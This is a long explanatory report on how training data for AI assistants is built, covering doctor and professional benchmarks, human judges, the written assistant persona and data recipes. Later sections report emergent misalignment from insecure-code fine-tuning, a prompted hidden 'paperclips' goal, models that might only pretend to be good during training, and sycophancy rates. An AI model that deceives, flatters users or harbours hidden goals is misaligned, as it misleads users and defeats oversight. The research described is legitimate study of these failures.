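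All of those models are now obsolete, and assistants are now compared with far better writers than Reddit users. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, compared models directly with doctors. It has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who wrote replies unaided got the lowest scores. Doctors who edited replies from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors, and OpenAI found that doctors who started from these newer replies no longer improved them on average.

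The Decoder reports OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. This is a good reason not to conclude that models practise medicine better than doctors. It matters less for training data, because a doctor who writes a demonstration has to write this kind of reply.

A harder test, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which a clinician wants help with their own work. About a third come from doctors deliberately trying to find models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), and the selection favours the most difficult conversations. The doctors who wrote the human answers worked in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* (Fierce Healthcare).

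| Who wrote the answers | Score out of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | Becker's Physician Leadership |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 48.1 | Becker's Physician Leadership |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians | 59.0 | Becker's Physician Leadership |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63.4 | OpenAI |

The basic GPT-5.4 scored only about four points higher than the doctors, and the workspace added another eleven. The lead has since grown, both for OpenAI's models and for those of other companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5.

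OpenAI built the test, and long answers that mention everything may score well on a checklist. The advantage for long answers is probably modest here, because the scoring procedure adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a different check, in which a panel of physicians compared models' answers with other physicians' answers, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The human writers again had unlimited time and the internet, but no AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, higher than the physicians on every criterion, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

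This is better evidence than a checklist score, although it also comes from a company with a product to sell. Together, these results make it unlikely that a typical doctor's unaided answer would still be a good example for a leading assistant to copy. They don't show whether a doctor could improve GPT-6 Astra's answers by editing them, because the 2026 comparisons used unaided doctors.

### Professionals' work and models' work

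*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models with professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average. Each task consists of a request and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or presentation, both based on something from the professional's job. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the professional's and the models' work without being told which was which, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

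In 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports much higher figures. Ties count in the model's favour, so the last column shows how often the professional's work was clearly better.

| Model | Year | Model won or tied | Professional won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
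| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

Comparisons with professionals are becoming less common as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which has newer results on GDPval tasks, ranks models against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866 (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess). The third-ranked model has 1856, which implies that the leader would beat it about 51% of the time on the usual Elo scale.

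GDPval's requests explain the task fully, which suits models. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried versions less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context. Professionals often get the shorter kind of request at work.

The same limit applies to a more recent comparison, Barton's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (2026), in which 12 junior accountants attempted simplified versions of four accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, and the best attempts reached about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Barton limits the conclusion to well-defined tasks of medium length. The study, from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, suggests that these developers would gain little from having junior accountants write answers to tasks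 like these.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

People who write worse answers than a model can still help to improve it, because they can often tell what is wrong with an answer without being able to write a better one.

A judge doesn't even need to be very good. Suppose a model has copied a group of writers so well that its answers are exactly as good and as varied as theirs. Draw two answers at random. On average, the better one is at the 67th percentile of the writers' quality and the worse one at the 33rd. If a judge picks the better one with probability $a$, the average percentile of the chosen answer is

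$$\frac{2}{3}a + \frac{1}{3}(1-a) = \frac{1+a}{3}$$

Choosing between two human-written answers at random gives an answer at the 50th percentile on average, the same as copying, so any judge who does better than guessing improves on the average writer. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which puts the chosen answer at the 61st percentile on average. With 64 answers to choose from, as in WebGPT, a perfect judge would reach the 98th. A developer can then train the model on the chosen answers and repeat the process, so the model isn't limited to the original writers' level.

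Judging can also be quicker. GDPval's professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, while an expert reviewer needed 109 to assess a model's attempt. If the expert checks one attempt and does the task from scratch whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is about

$$109 + 404\,(1 - w)$$

minutes, where $w$ is the share of attempts that the expert accepts. This saves time only if $w$ is above 27%. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's just 12.5% of the time, so using it this way would have slowed experts down. If they accepted 85% of attempts, the average would fall to about 170 minutes, and most of that would be reviewing.

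These calculations hold only if the judge's errors are independent, which they often aren't. Labellers who share a weakness for convincing-sounding answers will agree with one another and still be wrong. Choosing the best of many answers makes this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to include one that is wrong in a way judges like. Stiennon and colleagues found this with summaries. As they trained a model harder to raise its marks from the scoring model, people liked its summaries more at first and then much less.

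Expert judges also make mistakes. Pairs of GDPval graders agreed only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to re-examine comparisons GPT-5 had lost, the experts preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. In about another 29%, they judged it bad or worse, including about 3% in which they thought using it would have been catastrophic. A simple record of wins and losses counts all of these cases equally as losses.

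Omissions are particularly hard to judge, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from a test of tax work. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, so selling after that could have been very expensive. To notice the omission, a reviewer would have needed to work out the deadline themselves, which is much of the work of writing the answer.

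### Writers who use chatbots

A developer who pays for human writing may get a language model's output instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to summarise abstracts of research papers. The researchers used keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They studied only a few dozen workers, so the uncertainty is wider than that range. The task was also unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, which could do it in seconds.

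A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when they had no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. In a later survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of people recruited through Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

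When a writer submits a chatbot's answer as training data, the developer pays the price of a human-written answer for it. The chatbot's knowledge also differs from that of the model being trained, as a human writer's does. The follow-up found that summaries written with language models were good but resembled one another. A dataset full of them would lack variety, which LIMA's results suggest is valuable and which is a good reason to hire many people.

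But in the follow-up, summaries from workers asked not to use language models also contained less of the essential information. So enforcing the rule may give a developer more authentic data but a worse assistant. The rule makes most sense when the developer needs to know what people themselves would say, as in a survey or a collection of preferences, and less sense for ordinary answers that a good model could write just as well.

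### Replies that sound less human

People who play an assistant write like people, and many developers have assumed that users want this. In *HumT DumT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption using a measure of human-like tone that, roughly, compares how well a text fits after words such as "she said" with how well it fits after "it said". They applied it to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets and found that users tended to prefer the less human-like replies.

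Participants in a smaller study gave two reasons for disliking human-sounding replies. Pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer without adding information, and phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead people about what a machine can do. The researchers then used pairs of replies to train a model to sound less human. Its performance didn't suffer, and people preferred the new replies because they contained more information for their length and were more honest about coming from a machine.

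This weakens one of the remaining arguments for human writers, that people know instinctively how an assistant should talk. They know how to talk as people, but users seem to want something slightly different from an assistant. Human-written answers don't always sound too human, though. A writer can leave out the pleasantries, as LIMA's sources mostly did, and models add plenty of their own. Preferences also vary, and someone who is upset may want warmth more than information.

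### What people can still add

By late 2026, it is hard to justify hiring people to write ordinary answers for a leading assistant to copy on quality alone. GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals in about 85% of GDPval comparisons. Very few people could write a correct answer to a research mathematics problem, while GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test that includes such problems.

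In the remaining 15% of GDPval comparisons, the professional's work was clearly better than a strong model's. Such examples are worth having but hard to find. Long projects are a sensible place to look, because models did worst on the longest tasks in 2025, and so is work where the request is vague or the records conflict. Surge AI built its tax test around such cases, with 50 sets of messy records and problems that clients wouldn't know to raise.

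Low model scores on a hard test aren't enough to identify where human demonstrations would be useful. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores just 12% on their tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, so models have a lot to learn there. But a person can provide a useful demonstration only if they can do the task, and the score doesn't measure how many people can.

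A few human examples can also get a model to do something it can do but rarely does, as LIMA's 30 conversations did. Zhou and colleagues found that even six examples could determine whether a model could write text with a complicated structure. Once the model sometimes behaves as intended, judges can choose its best attempts, and the developer needs few further demonstrations.

The doctors now contribute mostly by reviewing answers instead of writing them. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes criteria for judging later ones. An expert needs the same knowledge to write a criterion as to write a full answer, but doesn't have to write well or at length. In Anna's case, a tax adviser could leave the agent's reply unchanged and add one requirement, that the answer must mention the August 2027 deadline.

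## What character is the writer asked to play?

Whether experts write answers or only criteria, they need some idea of what the assistant should be. Kelley had a clear idea when he played the part of his calendar program in the early 1980s. The program kept appointments, so scheduling the dentist for the wrong day was an error. InstructGPT's labellers played a general assistant that would take requests from anyone about almost anything, and no such machine existed for them to imitate.

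### What writers had to go on

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contains one of the early descriptions of the role. It calls for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant asks for details it needs, and might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. A harmless one politely refuses to help build a bomb. An honest one is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about its own abilities, and Askell and colleagues warn that imitating a humble, honest expert isn't enough for that. This is awkward for a person playing the assistant, because such an expert is roughly the best they can offer.

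Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words, and put them before each new request to get this behaviour from a language model. They describe the writing as ad hoc. The model continued the document, so its next reply resembled the assistant's earlier ones. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet models often avoided harmful behaviour. Nobody had trained them on the conversations, so they had presumably learned in pretraining how such a character would act.

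Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the conversations were always there. If $C$ stands for the conversations and $X$ for text that might follow them, the new model learns to make this gap small:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

This worked better than fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations themselves, probably because fine-tuning on so little text teaches a model to reproduce it, while this method copies what the model already infers about the assistant from the conversations.

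OpenAI gave its labellers more detail. The fullest account of the role in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is a set of instructions for judging answers in the final evaluations, not for writing them. A helpful answer responds to the question the user meant to ask, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user wants a polite reply to an email, the assistant shouldn't invent the excuse that the user can't come but is free next weekend. In borderline cases, judges used a human job as the standard, asking themselves which answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

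The instructions left out part of the standard. Applicants for the labelling work wrote sample answers to sensitive requests, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7, with an average of 6 as a rough cut-off. Labellers could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They probably agreed about the role more than strangers reading the same instructions would have, but some of that agreement reflected the researchers' unwritten preferences.

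### One request, two assistants

The InstructGPT paper includes a request its researchers wrote to resemble those from customers. It opens by describing a conversation with an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". The assistant introduces itself as an AI made by OpenAI, and the person asks to cancel their subscription. The text ends where the assistant must reply.

One careful labeller might write, "I'm sorry to see you go! What email address is on the account? I'll cancel it right away." Under the instructions, a request can be the start of a text for the model to continue, and a friendly assistant in such a text would probably reply this way. Most people would also like to hear this from a customer assistant.

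Another careful labeller might write, "I can't cancel it from here, but if you tell me which subscription you mean, I can explain how." This labeller imagines a real customer talking to a program that can't access anyone's account, so promising to cancel would mislead the customer.

Both labellers followed the instructions, but they disagree about what the assistant is. It is unclear from the request whether the assistant can access a billing system. The customer who typed something like this might have been testing a support bot for their own company. The labellers' choice could also depend on whether helpfulness or truthfulness takes priority, and OpenAI changed that order during the project.

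OpenAssistant's guidelines would have narrowed the writer's options. *OpenAssistant Conversations* reproduces rules against answering an unclear request when the reply could conflict with another reading of it, and against asking for personal information that could identify the user, which includes the email address.

An assistant trained on both kinds of reply would promise some users a cancellation and tell others that it can't help.

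### A thinly written part

In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the entire assistant role is underspecified. A language model predicts text partly by inferring what sort of person is writing. When developers first asked models to continue dialogues with a helpful AI assistant, the pretraining text contained no real examples of one. "Helpful, honest and harmless" rules out some behaviour but leaves open what the character cares about or why it talks to people, so the model had to fill in the rest. After ChatGPT became famous, text about this hastily drafted character entered the pretraining data of later models and became evidence of what assistants are like.

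In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that people chose most of the assistant's noticeable traits early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or models made them up to fill the gaps. One example is the assistant's habit of describing itself as a next-token predictor. This description gives the model almost no guidance, because predicting what a predictor would say is circular.

One reply to *the void* compares playing an AI assistant to playing an alien called a xyzzy. The player is told about the xyzzy's planet and climate, how it evolved and what it commonly says. Then someone asks about its favourite video games, and the player has to make something up and build on it. A labeller is in much the same position but can answer from their own human experience, which is how remarks about crying at films get into the data.

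In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of a model filling such a gap. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have encouraged this goal. The opening words also forced the model to supply some secret, so the example is evidence of where it finds missing details, not of what Claude is trying to do.

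Several replies argued that none of this is unique to machines. Richard Ngo wrote that a child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and works it out gradually. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, points out that people speaking as themselves are also speaking as a character they have chosen. This is a fair point about the thin starting description, but it doesn't help a developer much, because parents can correct a child's mistakes for years, while a labeller's answer goes into the training data as it is.

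Another commenter made the more serious objection that assistants tend to flatter users because people gave flattering answers high scores during reinforcement learning, not because of anything about AI in the models' training text. Someone else replied that models already flatter people before reinforcement learning, which adds little. The first commenter then read the studies and found mixed results. On one measure, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning changed the result by less than 5%, while on another the rate of flattery rose from about 20% to 30%. A third person thought reinforcement learning had caused a well-known episode of extreme flattery in ChatGPT. So scores probably determine part of the character, and nostalgebraist's account is most convincing for traits that nobody scored.

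### An example as evidence about the speaker

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, turn these ideas into a general account of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to write as many people and characters. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit this idea to earlier writers, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described chatbots as playing roles.

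On this view, a demonstration teaches more than its answer. Training on an answer $y$ to a request $x$ makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in response to $x$. With only two candidates, a careless character and a careful one, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{careful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{careless})}{P(y \mid x, \text{careful})}$$

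Suppose the odds that the assistant is the careless character rather than the careful one start at 1 to 99. When asked for a program, the careless character leaves a security hole half the time, and the careful one does so 1% of the time. One example with a hole multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of the careless character from 1% to 34%. A second raises it to 96%. But if the user asks for a program with a security hole, both characters will write one. The example then multiplies the odds by about one, so it gives almost no evidence about which character the assistant is.

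The effect of an answer in training therefore depends on the request it follows. Replies from Bunny, the stuttering chatbot that a writer invented for *No Robots*, are harmless if the training example includes the description of Bunny, because the assistant is then hesitating as instructed. Without the description, the same replies would be evidence that the assistant itself is timid.

The formula also clarifies a dispute about *the void*. Nostalgebraist worried that published fears about AI could give models a sinister character to play. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, agreed with most of the essay but thought later training would outweigh this effect. In his toy model, with one good and one bad character, such writing shifts the odds towards the bad one by a couple of bits, or about a factor of four. If later training favours the good character by 20 bits, a factor of about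 a million, the bad character remains very unlikely despite that shift.

Another commenter answered that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending. For those, the last fraction in the formula is one, and more examples of the same kind can't distinguish them from the good character. This seems right, and it applies to demonstrations generally. A model learns little from ten thousand flawless answers about cooking and spelling about how the assistant should behave when a user threatens it.

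Vivek Hebbar, who also commented, suspected that real training is too unlike Bayes' rule for such arguments to work well. His doubt also applies to the security-hole example.

Evidence from inside models supports the idea that the assistant grew out of existing characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of several models as they played many characters. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the model's default assistant. In models without assistant training, the same direction in this activity favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. OpenAI's judges pictured the role similarly when they imagined a customer assistant.

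Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character accounts for everything an assistant does. The underlying model might only simulate the assistant, or it might have its own aims and play the assistant to serve them. Examples of good answers would look the same in either case.

### Insecure code

Marks and colleagues also rely on an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the team classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, for instance because they expressed a wish to harm or dominate people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the figure was about 6%. Betley and colleagues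 called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports control experiments in which training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. In the teaching version the code was just as insecure, and only the reason for writing it had changed. The character-selection view predicts this, because a teacher's helper and a saboteur can write identical code in response to different requests. Developers have since used the same approach deliberately, rewording training requests to ask for the bad behaviour, which Marks and colleagues call *inoculation prompting*.

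The effect is smaller than the two-character example would suggest. In that example, two insecure programs were almost enough to identify the character. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 and still answered normally about four times out of five, even on questions chosen to bring out the problem. Perhaps training shifts the character much more slowly than Bayes' rule would, or the examples fit several characters. Marks and colleagues mention malice and sarcasm as two possible explanations for harmful answers.

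*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the result to the erosion of the model's earlier safety training. It finds that insecure code and harmful answers in general involve a shared direction in the model's internal activity, so training on one disturbs the other. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued that a model may learn to be harmful everywhere more easily than it learns to be harmful only in code.

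Erosion alone can't easily explain why the same code did no damage in the teaching version. Marks and colleagues describe a related result that it also can't easily explain, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Using old bird names doesn't weaken safety training, but a person who uses them is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. The other accounts may still be partly right about insecure code, since a shared internal direction could be how a model represents a malicious character.

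It is uncertain how far this applies to labellers' mistakes. Every answer in Betley's training set was insecure, while a careless labeller's errors are mixed in with thousands of decent answers by other people. A few bad answers probably won't make an assistant malicious. But if many of them share a trait, such as never admitting doubt or never asking what the user meant, the model could learn that trait as part of the assistant's personality and show it on subjects the labellers never wrote about.

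### Do longer descriptions help?

If the part is too thinly written, developers can write more of it. Chris Leong made this point in reply to *the void*, arguing that detailed written standards now leave less of a gap. OpenAI first published its standard, the Model Spec, in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Willison (2026), the document behind the constitution first came to light in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text that wasn't in its instructions and that it had apparently learned in training.

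These documents settle much of the disagreement about the subscription. Both require the assistant to be honest about what it can do, so it can't promise a cancellation it has no means of making. Both also explain how to treat instructions from a business that builds a product on the model. If a magazine has set the assistant up to handle its subscriptions and connected it to the billing system, "I'll cancel it right away" becomes a good answer. The labellers of 2022 didn't have this context, and without it they couldn't have used any standard, however long, to work out which reply was right.

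A written standard can also replace some of the labellers' individual judgement, so the people who write the standard take over part of the job of the people who write the answers. In Anthropic's method, a model compares answers with the standard, and one commenter on *the void* thought the resulting consistency might explain why Claude seems to have a more definite character than other assistants. OpenAI said it would explore how far its models could learn from the Model Spec directly.

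A model trained on a long standard can still follow it unevenly. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude told people what they wanted to hear in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The study doesn't compare Claude with a version trained on a shorter standard, so it doesn't show how much the constitution helped. It does suggest that a model may follow a general rule against flattery better on some subjects than on others.

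In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports a subjective impression that assistants have become less coherent even as models have become more capable. A commenter on *the void* had proposed a way to test whether assistants' usual oddities come from a badly written character. The test is to train an assistant to be consistent with everything written by and about a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln. If the Lincoln assistant lacked some of those oddities, the badly written character would be their likely cause.

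Developers may also have had a defensible reason for describing the character only briefly. Another commenter suggested that companies feel entitled to rule out obviously bad behaviour but are much more hesitant to decide who the assistant should be, since people disagree about what makes a good character. A short list such as "helpful, honest and harmless" lets companies avoid stating that decision, but the labellers then make it one answer at a time, and the model fills in whatever they leave open.

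Even a very long standard leaves the writer a lot to decide. Suppose the magazine has told its assistant to offer a discount to anyone who wants to cancel. One writer mentions the discount once and cancels as soon as the customer declines. Another asks why the customer is leaving, makes a second offer and then cancels. Both writers have obeyed the magazine without lying, but they have taught the model to be rather different characters.

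## How should fine-tuning data be built?

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly stopped asking one person to invent a request and then answer it. They take many requests from real users' conversations and have language models write nearly all the answers. People still write a few demonstrations, and they also judge answers and write the criteria for judging them.

### What current recipes contain

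*Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first model that the company Reflection has released for download. Reflection trained one version of Beam for work such as coding and another for conversation and safety, then combined them. The table gives figures for the conversation and safety version. All three training recipes draw on WildChat, a log of conversations from a free website offering the models behind ChatGPT.

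| Model | Demonstrations built on WildChat requests | Demonstrations with answers people wrote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 10.6% | 1.8% from OpenAssistant and *No Robots*, 10.6% from Aya | *Tulu 3* |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 14.1% | 0.3% from OpenAssistant, 4.6% from Aya | *Olmo 3* |
| Beam, conversation and safety | 17.9% | Some of those about the model's identity, which make up 0.5% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

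Aya is a multilingual collection that volunteers wrote or edited. The table leaves out FLAN, whose answers mostly come from older research datasets. OLMo 3 also has a version that reasons before answering. Its training data keeps the OpenAssistant volunteers' requests but replaces their answers with new ones from DeepSeek's R1 model.

### Requests from logs

The usual evidence that real requests help comes from retraining a model with and without them. When Tülu 3's developers left out WildChat, their smaller model's score fell from 12.4 to 7.5 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests with a reference model's answers. The average over 12 tests fell only from 60.1 to 58.9. OLMo 3's developers started from a basic mix and added one kind of data at a time. WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of the seven other additions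 raised it above 6.8.

These tests are less informative than they look, because removing WildChat from Tülu 3's data also removed 100,000 answers by GPT-4. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 models answer WildChat's users, then fine-tuned copies of one small model on 250,000 conversations each, using a different model's answers for each copy. The copies' AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0, so the choice of answering model can change this score by more than adding or removing WildChat did. The simulator experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which realistic opening requests helped somewhat, is better evidence because it didn't rely on copying logged answers.

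Logs also need cleaning. OLMo 3's developers removed or thinned out excessive greetings and requests for images, and thought this made the model behave better. They also capped WildChat at 35% of the requests for preference training. Beam's developers kept at most three identical requests from each cluster of similar ones.

Removing requests that a model can't fulfil leaves it without examples of how to respond to them, and users will go on making them. A text-only assistant, for instance, needs examples of explaining that it can't produce a photograph. Both Allen Institute recipes partly make up for this by including CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, some of which it has no means of fulfilling.

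OLMo 3's developers replaced logged answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1. In a longer conversation, this can make the later turns incoherent, because the user's second message was a reply to the old answer. If the user wrote "shorter, please" and the new answer is already two lines long, the assistant's next answer makes little sense as a demonstration.

Beam's developers avoided this by starting from a filtered WildChat request and having a simulated user continue the conversation. Conversations ran from 1 to 32 turns, ending early if the assistant repeated itself word for word or a follow-up seemed unnecessary. This method keeps the conversation coherent, but the later user messages are only as realistic as the simulator.

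### What the answering model passes on

Feuer and Hegde found that a model trained on another model's answers closely copies their style. Across 80 test replies, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times, and a small model trained on its answers used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times, and a model trained on its answers used it 331 times.

Skills carried over less reliably from teacher to student. Feuer and Hegde compared the two teachers on six tests and then compared their students. The better teacher had the better student only half the time, as would be expected by chance. Mixing several teachers' answers did not help either. A developer should therefore compare the students that candidate teachers produce, not just the teachers' scores.

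Some inherited errors are easy to remove. For example, OLMo 3's developers filtered out answers that mentioned other AI developers or another model's knowledge cutoff. A wrong date in a confidently worded answer about history is much harder to find. For answers that should come from the model's own knowledge, Beam's developers often used earlier versions of Beam as the teacher. This reduces the mismatch in knowledge but can pass on the earlier version's mistakes.

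### Reweighting a lopsided set

A developer who knows what users want can correct for a dataset's proportions by giving some examples more weight in the loss. Suppose a set of demonstrations is 50% stories, 30% questions and 20% advice, while users want 20%, 40% and 40%. The weight for each kind is the share users want divided by its share of the set.

| Kind | Examples | Share users want | Weight |
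|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 500 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Questions | 300 | 40% | 1.33 |
| Advice | 200 | 40% | 2 |

The weighted set has the right proportions, but a bad piece of advice now counts five times as much as a bad story. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted examples the set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{500(0.4)^2 + 300(1.33)^2 + 200(2)^2} \approx 708$$

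This is still better than deleting examples until the proportions are right, which would leave 500 in total (200 pieces of advice, 200 questions and 100 stories).

The same formula can guide what to collect next. With recalculated weights, the set would be worth about 987 examples after adding 200 pieces of advice, compared with about 719 after adding 200 stories. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that every example is equally informative and that the model learns nothing about advice from stories.

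Suppose a tenth of users' requests are for travel plans, but none of the 1,000 examples is a travel plan. Weighting can't correct this, because there are no travel plans to weight. If one of the examples were a travel plan, its weight would be 100 (10% divided by 0.1%), and that single answer would represent a tenth of users' requests. In either case, the developer has to collect more travel plans.

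The Allen Institute's developers chose their proportions mainly by testing models on benchmarks, rather than by matching how people use assistants. About 15% of OLMo 3 Instruct's demonstrations are for coding, compared with 4.2% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts in the 2025 study. The larger share could be reasonable, since a hard skill may need more examples than an easy one that people use more often. But benchmark scores don't measure whether the mix suits a developer's users.

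### Correcting the model's own work

Conversations written entirely by a person never include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to, where errors compound. One remedy is to let the model write first and have an expert correct its draft, or take over when the conversation starts to go wrong, much as Kelley did with his half-finished calendar program.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback on a model's attempts at problems:

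1. whether the answer was right
2. a reference solution
3. a critique that followed the model's own reasoning step by step

In the last two conditions, Kara and Ersoy trained the model to write, without the feedback, what it would have written after seeing the feedback. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than training with the right-or-wrong score. They attribute this to the critique changing only the parts where the reasoning failed. The experiment supports this form of feedback, but the critic was another language model, so it doesn't show that human experts would do as well.

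Once an expert has corrected a draft, the developer has two versions, the draft $y^-$ and the correction $y^+$. The developer could train the model to copy the correction, but can also use both versions. *Direct preference optimisation*, a common method for this, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

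Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model can move from it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the draft. If the expert leaves the first 300 words unchanged, those words have the same probabilities in both versions and cancel out, so training acts only from the first change onwards. Supervised fine-tuning would train on all 300 words again.

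Results from OLMo 3 suggest that the contrast between a better and a worse answer is valuable. When its developers fine-tuned an early version to copy answers from Qwen3 32B, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those same answers to much worse ones from a tiny model, the average rose to 72.9. So answers that are no longer good enough to copy can still be useful when paired with worse ones. However, the answers in each pair came from two different models, so the result may not apply to an expert's edits of a draft.

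Correction works only while experts can improve the drafts, and by April 2025 the doctors in OpenAI's study were no longer improving them on average. Reviewers can also fail to notice what a draft leaves out, like the tax deadline in Anna's case. Before paying for thousands of corrections, a developer could have other experts compare a few hundred drafts with their corrected versions, without telling them which is which.

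### Limiting what the writer can use

An expert correcting a draft may still add information unavailable to the model. The developer can prevent much of this by giving the expert only the documents and tools the assistant will have, and by including whatever the expert opens in the training example. The experiments with restricted wizards suggest that such limits also make people's choices easier for a program to learn. However, experts work more slowly without their usual sources and may give worse answers.

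A model's memory is harder to restrict, so developers have to test what it knows. Beam's developers asked an earlier version of the model each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort, and used its answers and refusals as demonstrations. About two thirds of them were refusals. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct answer scored 1, declining to answer 0.5, and a wrong answer 0. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

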